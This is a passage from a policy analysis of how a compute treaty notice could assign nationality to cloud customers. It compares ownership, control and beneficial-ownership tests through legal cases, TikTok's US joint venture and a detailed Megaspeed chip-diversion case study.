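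In October 1914 Continental Tyre sued Daimler for about £5,600 for goods supplied before the war. Daimler replied that paying would be trading with the enemy. The lower courts ruled for Continental Tyre, reasoning that an English company stayed English whoever owned it. The House of Lords dismissed the case in *Daimler Company, Limited v. Continental Tyre and Rubber Company (Great Britain), Limited* (1916) because the company's secretary had no authority to bring it.

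Lord Parker then considered the company's status, although he admitted that this was "strictly speaking, unnecessary." He thought that an English company trading through agents in England was presumably a friend, but that it took on an enemy character if the people actually in control lived in an enemy country or took instructions from enemies. The shareholders' nationality could be evidence of this but could not settle the matter. Because Germans held all but one share, Continental Tyre might have to prove that its secretary was not following German orders.

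Parker declined to set an ownership threshold, which he considered a job for Parliament. He also thought it would be a misfortune if everyone who dealt with a British company had to examine its shareholders first. His own test does little to reduce that burden, because finding out who instructs a company's managers is usually harder than finding out who owns it.

Two of the judges thought the company was still English. One of them, Lord Parmoor, pointed out that the war had suspended the German directors' powers, and that any employee in England who contacted them risked prosecution. The secretary denied any contact with them. If that was true, the Germans owned nearly all of the company but had no say in running it.

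### The American definition

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies, reviews foreign investments in American businesses. For these reviews, *§ 800.208 Control*, in the online federal regulations (eCFR), defines control as the power, "whether or not exercised," to decide important matters, including the operating budget, significant contracts, the appointment of senior managers and the handling of confidential technical information. An investor can have this power through votes, board seats, contracts, a special share or an informal understanding with other investors.

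The regulation's examples show how little the size of a stake can matter:

| Investor's stake | Investor's rights | Control? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent, as general partner of a partnership | Sole authority over all important matters | Yes |
| 7 percent | Can terminate significant contracts | Yes |
| 9 percent | Can veto important decisions, including the dismissal of senior executives | Yes |
| 13 percent | Appoints one of seven directors and has standard minority protections | No |
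| 20 percent | Has irrevocably agreed to stay passive, with two standard protections | No |

The standard protections for minority investors are vetoes against abuse by the majority owner. For example, a minority investor may be able to stop the company from selling all its assets or guaranteeing the majority owner's debts. These vetoes protect the investor's money without letting it run the business.

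Several investors can control the same company. Suppose one member of a three-member partnership has control, and the other two hold 49 percent each. If those two can veto major investments and choose the partnership's representatives on other companies' boards, they have control too. This is workable for CFIUS because it only needs to know whether any of the controlling partners is foreign. In a treaty notice, the same partnership could have three nationalities.

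CFIUS also asks whether investors act together. Five unrelated foreigners who together own half of a company control it if they have informally agreed to vote as a block, but not if each votes independently. This test is better for scattered Chinese shareholders than automatically adding up their stakes, although an informal agreement is hard to prove.

### British judges and Russian companies

Under British sanctions on Russia, a company's assets are frozen if a sanctioned person owns or controls it. Holding more than half of the shares or votes is enough, as is the right to appoint most of the board. A person also controls a company if it is reasonable to expect that he could, if he chose, get it to follow his wishes in most cases or in significant respects.

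British judges have disagreed about how far that last provision extends. In October 2023 the Court of Appeal suggested in *Mints*, a case brought partly by a bank almost entirely owned by Russia's central bank, that a sanctioned person controls any company in which he "calls the shots." President Putin, who is under British sanctions, "could be deemed to control everything in Russia," according to a passage quoted in Gherson's *What does the Mints judgment mean for Russian Sanctions?*. The judges blamed ministers for sanctioning Putin without thinking through the consequences. Their remarks did not bind later courts.

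The government soon issued guidance saying that Putin did not control every Russian company merely because he was president. In the later case of *Litasco*, an oil trading company belonging to the Russian group Lukoil sued a customer for an unpaid bill. Like Daimler, the customer said the law forbade it to pay. It argued that either Lukoil's former chief executive, Vagit Alekperov, or Putin controlled Litasco.

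The High Court judge rejected both arguments. Alekperov had left Lukoil's board shortly after Britain sanctioned him, as the law firm Debevoise (2023) notes. According to Harneys, another firm, the judge thought the test concerned influence that a person already had, so it was not enough that Putin could probably take over the company if he wanted to. Simmons & Simmons' *Ownership and control of Russian entities* lists *Hellard*, a later case, among those that have also tried to distinguish *Mints*.

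The European Court of Justice took a similarly cautious view in September 2026. Lithuania had put Inter Rao Lietuva, an electricity importer, on a national list of companies controlled by sanctioned people. A Russian energy company indirectly owned 51 percent of the importer, and the Russian state indirectly held much of the energy company, so Lithuanian officials concluded that Putin controlled both. Global Sanctions' *European Court of Justice judgment on national lists of entities* (2026) reports that the court required "objective and sufficiently solid" evidence of control. The court treated Russia's autocratic politics as relevant background but not as proof of control, and left the final decision to Lithuanian judges.

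A notification treaty would face the same issue with China. The Chinese government can put pressure on almost any company with staff or assets in China, as it did with the founders of Manus. If that counted as control, many American and European manufacturers would count as Chinese. The European court's approach is more useful because it requires evidence about the particular company. A nationality test would also require less proof than Lithuania's officials needed, because they had to connect the importer to one man, whereas a treaty official could stop at the Russian company that owned 51 percent.

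### How far up to look

Investment arbitrators have disagreed about how many layers of ownership to look through. A company cannot normally take its own government to arbitration at ICSID. Article 25(2)(b) of the ICSID Convention makes an exception if the two sides have agreed to treat a locally registered company as foreign "because of foreign control," but the convention does not define control.

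In an ICSID case registered in 2000, the Venezuelan highway company Aucoven had an American majority shareholder owned by a Mexican group. Venezuela argued that the Mexican group actually controlled Aucoven, which would have ended the case because Mexico had not joined the ICSID Convention. But the highway contract referred to the majority shareholder's nationality, and the arbitrators accepted that as a reasonable test.

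The arbitrators in *TSA v. Argentina* looked further up the ownership chain. TSA was an Argentine company with a Dutch parent, but an Argentine citizen controlled the parent. The majority treated foreign control as an objective limit on their powers, as Kluwer Arbitration Blog (2009) explains, and refused to hear the claim. Both tribunals applied the phrase "foreign control", but the first had a contract that specified how far up the chain to look. Treaty drafters could specify this for officials too.

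### What counts as evidence

An official cannot apply any of these definitions as a formula. The American and British rules both refer to votes and board appointments, plus an open category ("other means" in the American text) that can include loans, licenses and business relationships. ICSID tribunals have mostly looked at shareholdings, votes and who manages the company.

| Evidence | Suggests control | Usually not enough alone |
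|---|---|---|
| Board seats | The right to fill most of them | One seat of seven |
| Appointment rights | Choosing or dismissing the chief executive | Being consulted about candidates |
| Vetoes | Over the budget or major contracts | Over a sale of the whole business |
| Debt | The lender approves spending or can vote the shares after a default | An ordinary bank loan |
| Licenses | The licensor can withdraw technology the company cannot replace | A fixed license for one product among many |
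| One dominant customer | The customer also has a stake or decides what the company works on | A large share of revenue |

The last row needs some care because a company can depend on a customer without being controlled by it. ByteDance's reported subsidiary Spring provided most of Nscale's revenue in 2025, and Nscale would surely listen if Spring complained. That does not make Nscale a Chinese company, since it can refuse a request and look for other customers. A small AI laboratory that trains models only for one Beijing client, to the client's specifications and on the client's data, is closer to being controlled by its customer.

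### Control by contract

China's internet groups have shown that a company can control another without owning any of it. Where limits on foreign ownership keep a group's Cayman Islands parent from owning the company that holds the Chinese operating license, Chinese citizens, commonly the founders or senior employees, own it instead. They then sign a set of contracts with the group's Chinese subsidiary:

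- A service agreement moves most of the profits to the group as fees.
- A power of attorney gives the group the shareholders' votes.
- An option lets the group, or someone it chooses, buy the shares at a very low price.
- A pledge of the shares makes it difficult for the owners to sell them to anyone else.

The licensed company is called a variable interest entity, a term from American accounting rules. Those rules require a group to include such a company in its own accounts if the group directs the company's main activities and takes most of its gains or losses. The groups describe the contracts at length in their annual reports.

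These contracts seldom change the nationality of a business inside China, which will be Chinese by registration and headquarters anyway. They matter more when officials add up a group's leases, because officials who looked only at shareholdings would leave out the licensed company and undercount the group's compute.

A group could also use the same contracts abroad. Suppose a Singaporean engineer owns all of a Singapore company and signs these four agreements with a Beijing group. The company is Singaporean by incorporation, by ownership and, if its managers work there, by headquarters. Only a control test would connect it to Beijing, and the official would have to see the contracts to apply it.

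Control through contracts can fail. In 2011, Yahoo, which held a large stake in Alibaba, told its investors that Alibaba's payment business, Alipay, had passed to a company that Alibaba's founder Jack Ma largely owned. Alibaba's management had also ended the contracts that had kept Alipay under the group's control. Contracts only give control if the registered owner cooperates or a court is willing to enforce them, so a group planning to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on compute might prefer to own the shares.

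### Small state holdings with special rights

Governments can also gain influence with very few shares. In 2021, a company owned by Chinese state bodies bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and took one of its three board seats. Press reports describe similar stakes in parts of other Chinese internet groups. An ownership threshold would not capture a 1 percent holding. Under the American definition, one seat out of three would probably not count as control either, unless the state also had vetoes or appointment rights.

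When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in June 2025, the American government received a single "golden share" that lets the president veto certain decisions, including moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh or production out of the country. Under the CFIUS definition of control, U.S. Steel might well count as both Japanese and American.

A treaty could base the customer's nationality on its commercial controllers and record any special state share on a separate line. This would be simpler than disregarding government vetoes that only protect local jobs or national security, because Beijing would probably describe its own special shares in the same way.

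### Ventures with two or three owners

In a joint venture, the partners share control on purpose. Suppose a Beijing group and a Dubai company set up a venture in Singapore, with managers who work there. In some versions a South Korean company joins them. The nationality depends on the shares, the partners' agreement and the test:

| Shares and rights | Headquarters of venture; of ultimate parent | Owners with 50 percent or more | Control |
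|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing 50, Dubai 50; both must agree | Singapore; none, or both China and the UAE | China and the UAE | China and the UAE |
| Dubai 51, Beijing 49; standard protections | Singapore; UAE | UAE | UAE |
| Dubai 51, Beijing 49; Beijing can veto the budget | Singapore; UAE | UAE | UAE and China |
| Beijing 40, Dubai 30, South Korea 30; each votes freely | Singapore; none | None | None |
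| Beijing 40, Dubai 30, South Korea 30; Beijing and the Koreans vote together | Singapore; none | None | China and South Korea |

The 50/50 venture may have two ultimate parents or none, depending on which established rules are applied. Under international accounting standards, partners have joint control when important decisions need everyone's consent. Neither partner then treats the venture as a subsidiary, so it would not appear on the Beijing group's list of subsidiaries. Under US merger rules, which require companies to notify the government before large acquisitions, anyone with 50 percent or more of a company's voting shares controls it, so a 50/50 company has two ultimate parents.

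The merger rules' approach suits a treaty better, because each partner can block a decision and both may use the chips. The US chip rules refer only to an "ultimate parent company," in the singular, so they can leave the same gap for a 50/50 venture as for Investco.

The way partners agree to settle disagreements may also determine who controls the venture. Some agreements give the chair of the board a casting vote. If the Beijing group appoints the chair, it can win every tied vote on ordinary business even though it owns only half. In other ventures the partners take turns appointing the chair, so a strict control test would change the customer's nationality every year or two. Listing both partners for the whole lease would be more sensible.

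In a 51/49 venture, the smaller partner will nearly always have some vetoes, and a provider's lawyer would mostly have to separate those that protect its investment from those that help it run the business. Control of a three-party venture depends more on which partners vote together. The Beijing group's 40 percent is not a majority, but the group needs only one partner to vote with it.

### TikTok's American joint venture

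A real case shows how much can remain unsettled even when the shares and directors are public. A 2024 American law required ByteDance to give up TikTok's US operations or see the app banned. In January 2026 a new joint venture took over responsibility for American users' data, content moderation and the security of the recommendation algorithm. Fortune (2025) reported the planned shareholdings from a company memo:

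| Shareholder | Share |
|---|---|
| Oracle (United States) | 15 percent |
| Silver Lake (United States) | 15 percent |
| MGX (United Arab Emirates) | 15 percent |
| Other new investors | 5 percent |
| Affiliates of existing ByteDance investors | 30.1 percent |
| ByteDance | 19.9 percent |

Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements* lists a board of seven, most of them American. The directors include an executive each from Oracle, Silver Lake and MGX, as well as Shou Chew, the chief executive of TikTok's global business. TechInformed reported that, under terms the White House had set out earlier, ByteDance could choose one director and had no place on the security committee.

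Besides its shares, ByteDance kept e-commerce, advertising and marketing, which the announcement left with the American subsidiaries of TikTok's global business. Two investors in rival companies and a former TikTok employee allege in *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026), a court filing by the lawyer Brendan Ballou, that ByteDance still owns the recommendation algorithm and licenses it to the venture. They also allege that the venture depends on ByteDance's engineers and internal software, and that American users have the same app as people in many other countries. They are suing to challenge the deal, which gives them good reason to stress these ties, and the filing contains no court findings.

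The US Justice Department reached a very different conclusion in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026). A 2022 law had banned apps from government devices if they came from ByteDance or "an entity owned by ByteDance." The department's lawyers decided that "owned" meant a controlling stake. They argued that people call Mark Zuckerberg the owner of Meta because his shares carry extra votes, but nobody would call an ordinary shareholder its owner. They also pointed to the 2024 law, which sets its own 20 percent threshold for foreign ownership. The following month, *Rescission of M-23-13* (Vought, 2026) relied on their opinion to lift the ban across the government.

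Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026) objects that a 19.9 percent stake is plainly still ownership. The opinion has another weakness. It quotes a court's remark that a reasonable person might regard a company's largest shareholder as its owner, then names Oracle, Silver Lake and MGX as the venture's likely owners, even though ByteDance's stake is larger than any of theirs. The three together hold more than ByteDance, but still only 45 percent.

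The department relied on a letter from the venture's own general counsel for its facts about the venture's independence, and it acknowledged that different facts could cast doubt on its reading. Since government lawyers advising the White House worked from a company's description of itself, a compute provider's staff will probably do the same.

The joint venture is also a compute customer, since it keeps and retrains the algorithm in Oracle's cloud. If it rented chips in Norway, a notice based on incorporation or headquarters would name the United States. No shareholder has a majority, so the venture has no ultimate parent if that term requires majority ownership. American investors together own more than half, according to the venture's general counsel.

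ByteDance's stake and single director resemble the CFIUS example of an investor who holds 13 percent and one of seven board seats and does not have control. The license is harder to judge. ByteDance would have power over the most valuable part of the business if it could withdraw the algorithm or dictate changes to it, but the venture says it retrains, tests and updates the algorithm itself. On the public evidence, "United States" seems the best single answer, though an official in another country who had read the license might reasonably add "China."

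### The cost of a wider test

A control test can cover contracts, vetoes and alliances that an ownership test misses. To apply it, officials have to obtain private agreements and judge how much each right matters, and two officials can honestly disagree. The American definition counts unused power as control, while the judge in *Litasco* looked for influence that already existed. A Chinese group with an option to buy a majority of a Singapore company might therefore have control under the American definition but not under the *Litasco* approach.

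Such disagreements can last a long time, as the case of the fertilizer maker EuroChem shows. Its founder, the Russian businessman Andrey Melnichenko, moved his shares into a trust and gave up his formal roles. The shares later passed to his wife. According to Trade Treasury Payments' *The EuroChem case*, the company argued that neither of them controlled it and that the EU and Britain had never sanctioned it. In July 2025 a British court nevertheless stopped two banks from paying EuroChem, citing a possible breach of EU sanctions. The EU's highest court later issued an order that European Interest's *Top EU Court carves out EuroChem from Russia sanctions web* presents as a victory for the company.

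Large payments depended on who controlled EuroChem. Less depends on a treaty notice, so governments that disagree about who controls a customer could record both answers. They could reduce disagreement by agreeing on a short list of rights that count as control, such as appointing the chief executive or vetoing the budget. But a group's lawyers would then know which rights to give up, and might keep others that worked nearly as well, such as a veto over hiring senior engineers.

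### Who controls Meridian

Meridian is an easier case than TikTok. The Shenzhen firm appoints Meridian's chief executive and can veto its budget, and the American definition lists both powers. Neither is a standard minority protection. The veto would count even if the firm had never used it. The British test would probably give the same result even on the narrower reading in *Litasco*, because managers in Shenzhen already direct the budget and the engineers.

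Investco may also have control, since it has 60 percent of the votes. Its two half-owners, the Shenzhen firm and the Singaporean individual, would have to agree on how to use them. A notice with room for several controllers could therefore list China and Singapore. If it had room for only one, China would be the better choice, because the Shenzhen firm can use its powers over Meridian without anyone else's consent. The Malaysian fund has 30 percent but no special rights, so it would not count as a controller.

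The Shenzhen firm could still fall below the ownership threshold by selling one share of Investco, but it would keep control of Meridian unless it gave up the veto and the right to choose the chief executive. To identify this control, the provider would need to see the agreement that grants those rights, since Meridian's share register would not mention it.

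## Beneficial ownership and front companies

Even with that agreement, the provider would know only that a company in Shenzhen controls Meridian. A beneficial ownership test traces the whole chain of companies to the beneficial owner, the human being who ultimately owns or controls the customer, whatever names are in the register.

Banks in most countries already have to look for beneficial owners, because money launderers often hide behind companies. Treaty drafters could therefore borrow a definition that compliance staff know and, in some countries, use an existing register of owners. They would have to add a step in which the official completing a notice assigns the owner to a state, because banks can stop once they have identified the person.

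### The Financial Action Task Force's definition

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, defines a beneficial owner as "the natural person(s) who ultimately owns or controls a customer." A natural person is a human being, not a company. The definition also covers anyone for whom someone else carries out a transaction. A woman who owns no shares in a corporate customer could therefore be a beneficial owner if the company was renting chips for her.

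Under the FATF's standards, a bank looks for this person in three steps:

1. It identifies everyone with a controlling ownership interest. Countries can choose the threshold, up to a maximum of 25 percent, and many have chosen exactly that.
2. If nobody reaches the threshold, or the bank doubts that those who do are the real owners, it looks for people who control the company in some other way, such as through a contract.
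3. If it still finds nobody, it records the senior managing official, usually the chief executive.

When a bank finds no beneficial owner for a company, FATF guidance tells it to record the chief executive as a manager, not as an owner. A company with thousands of small shareholders may therefore have no beneficial owner. Many countries also let banks skip the search for companies listed on a stock exchange, which already have to disclose their large shareholders.

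A 25 percent threshold is lower than the 50 percent in American sanctions rules, but a founder can still get under it by giving five relatives 20 percent each. A bank would find him only if it also asked who told the relatives how to vote.

Under an EU regulation that applies from July 2027, banks examining a long chain of companies will multiply the stakes down the chain and also check whether someone controls each company. A person with a bare majority at every level will therefore still count as a beneficial owner.

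### Who can see the registers

In Recommendation 24, the FATF asks countries to give their authorities quick access to accurate, up-to-date information on who owns and controls companies. A country can use a central register or an equally effective system. The FATF does not require countries to give the public or foreign cloud providers access to this information.

The United States has largely abandoned its register of beneficial owners. Congress created it through the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021, and the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) expected more than 30 million companies to file. In March 2025, FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States. Only foreign companies registered to do business there still have to report, and they may leave out American owners. A Beijing group could therefore own a Delaware company through nominees, and the company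 would not have to report its owners.

American banks still ask their customers about ownership under a separate regulation, the Customer Due Diligence Rule. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) describes changes to this rule that FinCEN proposed on November 17, 2026. Banks would no longer have to collect the information each time a company opened another account. FinCEN would also confirm that banks may ask about immigration status where other risks justify it, and bar them from accepting an individual taxpayer number in place of a Social Security number.

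The law firm welcomes the first change because it sees little value in collecting the same facts repeatedly. That is probably right for ordinary businesses, but if a front company changed owners between opening two accounts, the bank's files might list the old owner for longer. The proposal would not restore the company register, and a compute provider cannot normally see a bank's files.

Many EU countries let anyone search their beneficial ownership registers until November 2022, when the European Court of Justice ruled that public access interfered too much with owners' privacy. A 2024 directive gives access to people with a "legitimate interest" in fighting money laundering, including journalists and campaign groups. A data center that needs ownership information to complete a form about AI chips might not qualify.

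Singapore companies must identify anyone who holds more than 25 percent of their shares or votes, or who otherwise has significant control, and send the details to the companies registry. Police and other public agencies can see this information, but the public can't. Since June 2025, companies have also had to tell the registry which of their directors and shareholders are nominees and whom they represent. The public can see which shareholders are nominees, but not whom they represent.

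The British Virgin Islands, a British territory where foreigners have registered hundreds of thousands of companies, began requiring beneficial ownership filings in January 2025. The ownership threshold is 10 percent, and outsiders again need a legitimate interest to see the filings. A customer with a 15 percent owner could therefore have a beneficial owner under the territory's rules but none under Singapore's.

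All these registers rely mostly on what companies report about themselves. Someone willing to lie to a compute provider can tell the registrar the same lie, although lying to a registrar usually carries a legal penalty.

### Converting a person into a state

Even when a provider identifies a customer's beneficial owner, the owner's country of citizenship, country of residence and main place of business may all differ. In its 2024 court petition, ByteDance described its founder, who owned 21 percent of the company, as a Chinese national living in Singapore. His stake is below the usual threshold for beneficial ownership. If an official still counted him as a beneficial owner because he had some other form of control, ByteDance would be Chinese based on his citizenship but Singaporean based on his residence.

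Alibaba has no shareholder near 25 percent, so the search for a beneficial owner would probably end with a senior manager. If the provider chose the chairman, Joe Tsai, who is a Canadian citizen, the treaty's records would attribute the compute of a company in Hangzhou to Canada. A firm owned by the Chinese state has no human owner either, although it is clearly Chinese.

People can also buy a new nationality. Several Caribbean countries grant citizenship to investors for a few hundred thousand dollars. This costs far more than registering a company but very little compared with a large compute lease, and the owner does not have to change anything about the business.

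Beneficial ownership is a poor nationality test by itself, but it is more useful for correcting the other tests. If a Singaporean turns out to hold shares for someone in Beijing, the official can move those shares to the Beijing total and apply the ownership or control test again.

### How a nominee hides an owner

A nominee arrangement takes very little paperwork. The nominee signs a declaration that he holds the shares for someone else, and often an undated transfer form that lets the real owner take the shares back at any time. A nominee director may also sign an undated resignation letter. The real owner can keep these documents in another country while the nominee's name appears in the companies register.

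Having a local director is weak evidence that a Singapore company is locally controlled, and equally weak evidence that it is a front, because many foreign founders hire their Singapore director from a service firm. A compliance officer who treated every such director as suspicious would reject many ordinary businesses.

Finding the person behind a company can take a criminal investigation. In a Singapore case about allegedly fraudulent server purchases, the Singapore Police Force (2026) described three of the accused as key officers of the companies involved. Police had to investigate to establish that a fourth man, Li, controlled a company called Luxuriate Your Life. Prosecutors have charged all four people and four companies. A compute provider cannot seize documents or question people under threat of punishment, as the police can.

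### Megaspeed's three owners

Megaspeed International, the Singapore cloud company that US officials are investigating, has had three owners. According to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026), it dates from 2015, when it was called 7Road International. It began as part of 7Road, a Chinese game company. Cheong (2026), in *Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to review export control compliance*, mentions 7Road's ties to state-backed investors, while US senator Tom Cotton called 7Road a government-owned cloud company in a letter to the Commerce Department (Cotton, 2025).

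In March 2023, the company took its present name, and Huang Le Limited, reportedly a British Virgin Islands company, became its owner. Huang Le, a businesswoman also known as Alice Huang, became the company's managing director that month.

Megaspeed's ownership changed again in November. Liang (2026) used Singapore registry records to trace all 10 million shares to Swiftdata, a Singapore company then only weeks old (*Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm*). Huang left the board on November 10. Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean also known as James Tan, joined it that day with a second director, Kang Kai, who left in December. Kang's name still appears in the filings of Megaspeed's overseas subsidiaries. Tan is now the only director of both Megaspeed and Swiftdata.

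When Liang visited Swiftdata's registered address in November 2026, she found an interior design firm. The firm's co-founder said he had worked there for more than four years and did not know Swiftdata. The two companies have the same company secretary, which may explain the shared address. A year earlier, Cheong and Lim had looked for another of Tan's companies at a co-working space, where a receptionist found no record of it (*The Megaspeed Mystery*, 2025). Companies often use an address only for mail, so neither visit proves that Swiftdata is a front. But an official could not learn from the address where Swiftdata's owner was.

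The new directors joined a week before the US license requirement for companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent took effect on November 17, 2023. The timing could suggest that the November changes were a response to the requirement, but no public document explains them. 7Road had already given up the company in March, months before BIS published the requirement, so that change may have been unrelated.

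### What happened to the chips

Megaspeed had almost no revenue in 2023. Bloomberg reported that its affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, including about 136,000 chips. That is nearly sixty times as many chips as at Glomfjord. The total works out to roughly $34,000 per chip, a plausible price for processors sold in complete servers.

Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* describes Bloomberg's finding that Megaspeed had imported more hardware than its disclosed data centers seemed able to hold. Cotton's letter relays a New York Times report that American officials found restricted chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data center. Neither finding shows that chips went to China, though boxed chips are much easier to ship elsewhere than chips in use. A company buying this quickly might have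 been waiting for space and power, or might have rented buildings it had not disclosed.

BIS made a voluntary check at Megaspeed on June 24, 2025, with Huang present, according to *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang* (Ministry of Home Affairs, 2026). Singapore's ministry did not give the result. Malaysia's trade ministry has denied clearing Megaspeed and is checking for illegal re-exports (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*). The trade ministry said Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate, Speedmatrix, imported servers and AI chips for its own use in rented data centers.

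Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, according to a joint statement by the US Commerce and Justice departments (summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*, 2026). Nvidia has also said it found no evidence of diversion, and in October 2026 its chief executive called its dealings with Megaspeed "normal and not unusual." These positions are compatible, since a supplier may stop selling as a precaution. Megaspeed says no verifiable evidence supports the reports about its business. In November 2026 it hired an American law firm to count its chips and review its compliance with export rules.

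### Who ran Megaspeed, and who paid for it

An official who relied on the register would have thought Huang's role ended in November 2023. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, explaining why police investigated her in 2025, describes her as the "then-CEO, Chairperson, and one of the key controllers". Megaspeed has said that she left in August 2025. The list of directors may have been accurate throughout, since a chief executive does not have to sit on the board, but it did not identify everyone who ran the company.

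The police concluded that Huang had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role. They gave her a stern warning and barred her from returning to Singapore, but did not find enough evidence that she had committed any offense over the suspected false declarations. A provider that asked Megaspeed in 2024 who controlled it would have had no better way to check the answer than the police had at first.

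C4ADS (2026), a Washington research organization that traces illicit networks through trade and company records, also examined Megaspeed's ownership. It described "a web of ultimate beneficial owners that may have ties" to China. Megaspeed is one of the most closely watched companies in the chip trade, yet even specialists with access to corporate data did not state these ties as fact. Their report repeats the press figure of $4.6 billion in imports, so it is not independent confirmation of that figure.

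Megaspeed's accounts show another limit of tracing share ownership. At the end of 2023, the company had assets of $32.9 million and liabilities of $22.9 million, leaving about $10 million for its shareholder. A year later, its assets and liabilities had each grown to almost $3 billion, so money it owed to others had paid for nearly all its assets. It had also lost about $20 million, so unless Swiftdata contributed more capital, its liabilities exceeded its assets.

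One of those other parties was Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company that Alibaba owns. *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), a Reuters report published in The Straits Times, describes internal records of about $13.3 billion in deals from 2024 and 2025. The deals include billions of dollars in refundable deposits from Apex and agreements for computing capacity through 2028. The total combines contracts, deposits, loans and linked transactions, so it may count some money more than once.

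Apex also has a claim on some of the equipment. Cheong and Liang (2026), in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*, found that Speedmatrix had pledged computer and network equipment to Apex in June 2024, in case Speedmatrix failed to meet its contractual obligations. The pledge was still active in November 2026. It would be normal for a customer that had paid large deposits to want security, and the pledge gives Apex no votes.

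Culper Research, a short seller that would profit from a fall in Nvidia's share price, alleged in May 2026 that Alibaba may have financed Megaspeed's chip purchases through Apex. The records Reuters reviewed make this more plausible, but they do not show that Alibaba controlled Megaspeed, because a customer can pay in advance without deciding how its supplier is run. Alibaba says Apex never diverted restricted chips.

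For a treaty about compute rentals, Apex matters more than Megaspeed because it is the customer. It is also much easier to classify, because it seems to be an ordinary Alibaba subsidiary with an unfamiliar name. Its registered address is in a building that Alibaba leases with Lazada, its South-East Asian online shopping business, and an official who followed the ownership chain would arrive at Alibaba's headquarters in Hangzhou.

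### What each test would have returned

Megaspeed could appear in a treaty's records as a customer too. The internal records include about $300 million in cloud contracts between its own Singapore and Malaysian companies. The entries below use public records where they exist, and the press and government accounts where they don't:

| Test | Before March 2023 | March to November 2023 | Since November 2023 |
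|---|---|---|---|
| Place of incorporation | Singapore | Singapore | Singapore |
| Declared head office | Singapore | Singapore | Singapore |
| Place where executives work | Unknown | Unknown | China, if press reports are right |
| Headquarters of parent | China | Unknown | Singapore, if Swiftdata is the ultimate parent |
| Owner of 50 percent or more | China | Unknown; the owner was reportedly a British Virgin Islands company | Singapore, if Swiftdata is not a nominee |
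| Control | China | Probably Hong Kong, through Huang | Hong Kong at least in part until August 2025; then unknown |
| Beneficial owner | Unknown | Probably Huang, judging by the owner's name | Not public |

The clearest signs of a Chinese connection date from the period when Megaspeed did almost no business. By 2024, when its revenue reached $294 million, a provider searching public records could have found only Singapore companies and Singaporean officers. The provider could reasonably have entered "Singapore" on a notice, but other governments could not have learned from that entry why the US government was worried.

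The test based on where executives work might have done better. Cotton's letter cites a New York Times report that Megaspeed's executives were mostly in China and that Tan lived in Shanghai. Immigration records could have confirmed or refuted this, but a provider would not have had them.

A test based on control would have assigned the customer to Hong Kong, where Huang is resident and which the US chip rules treat as part of China. Only someone who knew of her continuing role could have recorded this. Singapore's ministry called her "one of" the controllers, so there may have been others in other countries.

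A line on the form for parent companies in the previous three years, like the one for previous headquarters, would have worked better than most of these tests. Megaspeed's entry would then have been "Singapore, formerly China" until March 2026, which covers the whole period of the imports Bloomberg counted. If Megaspeed had answered honestly, no investigation would have been needed, and an official could have caught a false answer by checking the company's old name and share register.

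### Where the inquiries stand

On November 23, 2026, BIS announced that it was adding Megaspeed to the Entity List, along with Swiftdata, Apex and four other companies in South-East Asia (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion, but did not state that any diversion had happened. BIS will normally refuse licenses to supply them.

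BIS did not name a parent for Apex in the listing, so a reader who had only the official text would see just another Singapore firm. Alibaba, however, has publicly defended Apex and says it will use all legal avenues to protect its rights and reputation.

The listing may not cover the whole Megaspeed group. The group's 2024 accounts mention seven subsidiaries in five overseas markets. Three of the seven listed names are Megaspeed, Swiftdata and Apex, so at most four of those subsidiaries can be on the list. While the Affiliates Rule is suspended, BIS has to list the rest one by one.

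The US Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation, but no charges against Megaspeed have become public. In Singapore, police are still investigating Megaspeed and six people over possible false declarations about servers sent from Singapore to Malaysia. None of the six has been in Singapore since the inquiry began in February 2025. The ministry says the police need records from the countries the servers came from and ended up in, and that Supermicro, an American server maker, has provided only limited cooperation.

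### Servers ordered for someone else

An American criminal case in March 2026 also involved Supermicro's servers. Prosecutors charged three people linked to the company with conspiring to divert AI servers to China, but did not charge Supermicro itself. They alleged that a company in South-East Asia ordered the servers as if for its own use, that others then repacked them for shipment to China, and that the conspirators set out dummy servers to deceive inspectors.

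If the allegations are true, the buyer was a front for customers in China. It needed dummy servers because an inspector can count the servers in a room. A front that rented compute would not need dummies, since the real chips would stay where the provider installed them and only the login credentials would go to someone else.

### Meridian with a nominee

Suppose the Singaporean who owns half of Investco is a nominee for the Shenzhen firm's founder, a Chinese citizen who lives in Shenzhen and owns 60 percent of that firm. The founder's stake through the firm is 60 percent of its 40 percent interest in Meridian, or 24 percent. His hidden half of Investco's 60 percent adds another 30 percent:

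| Person | Interest in Meridian if the Singaporean is the real owner | Interest if he is the founder's nominee |
|---|---|---|
| The founder | 24 percent | 54 percent |
| The Singaporean | 30 percent | 0 percent |

If the threshold were 25 percent and nobody behind the Malaysian fund or the Shenzhen firm's other shares had a large enough stake, a provider that believed the register would identify the Singaporean as Meridian's only beneficial owner and list Singapore in the notice. The FATF's steps do not require a provider to look for other forms of control once it has found an owner it has no reason to doubt. If the provider learned about the nominee, it would identify the founder as the only beneficial owner and list China instead.

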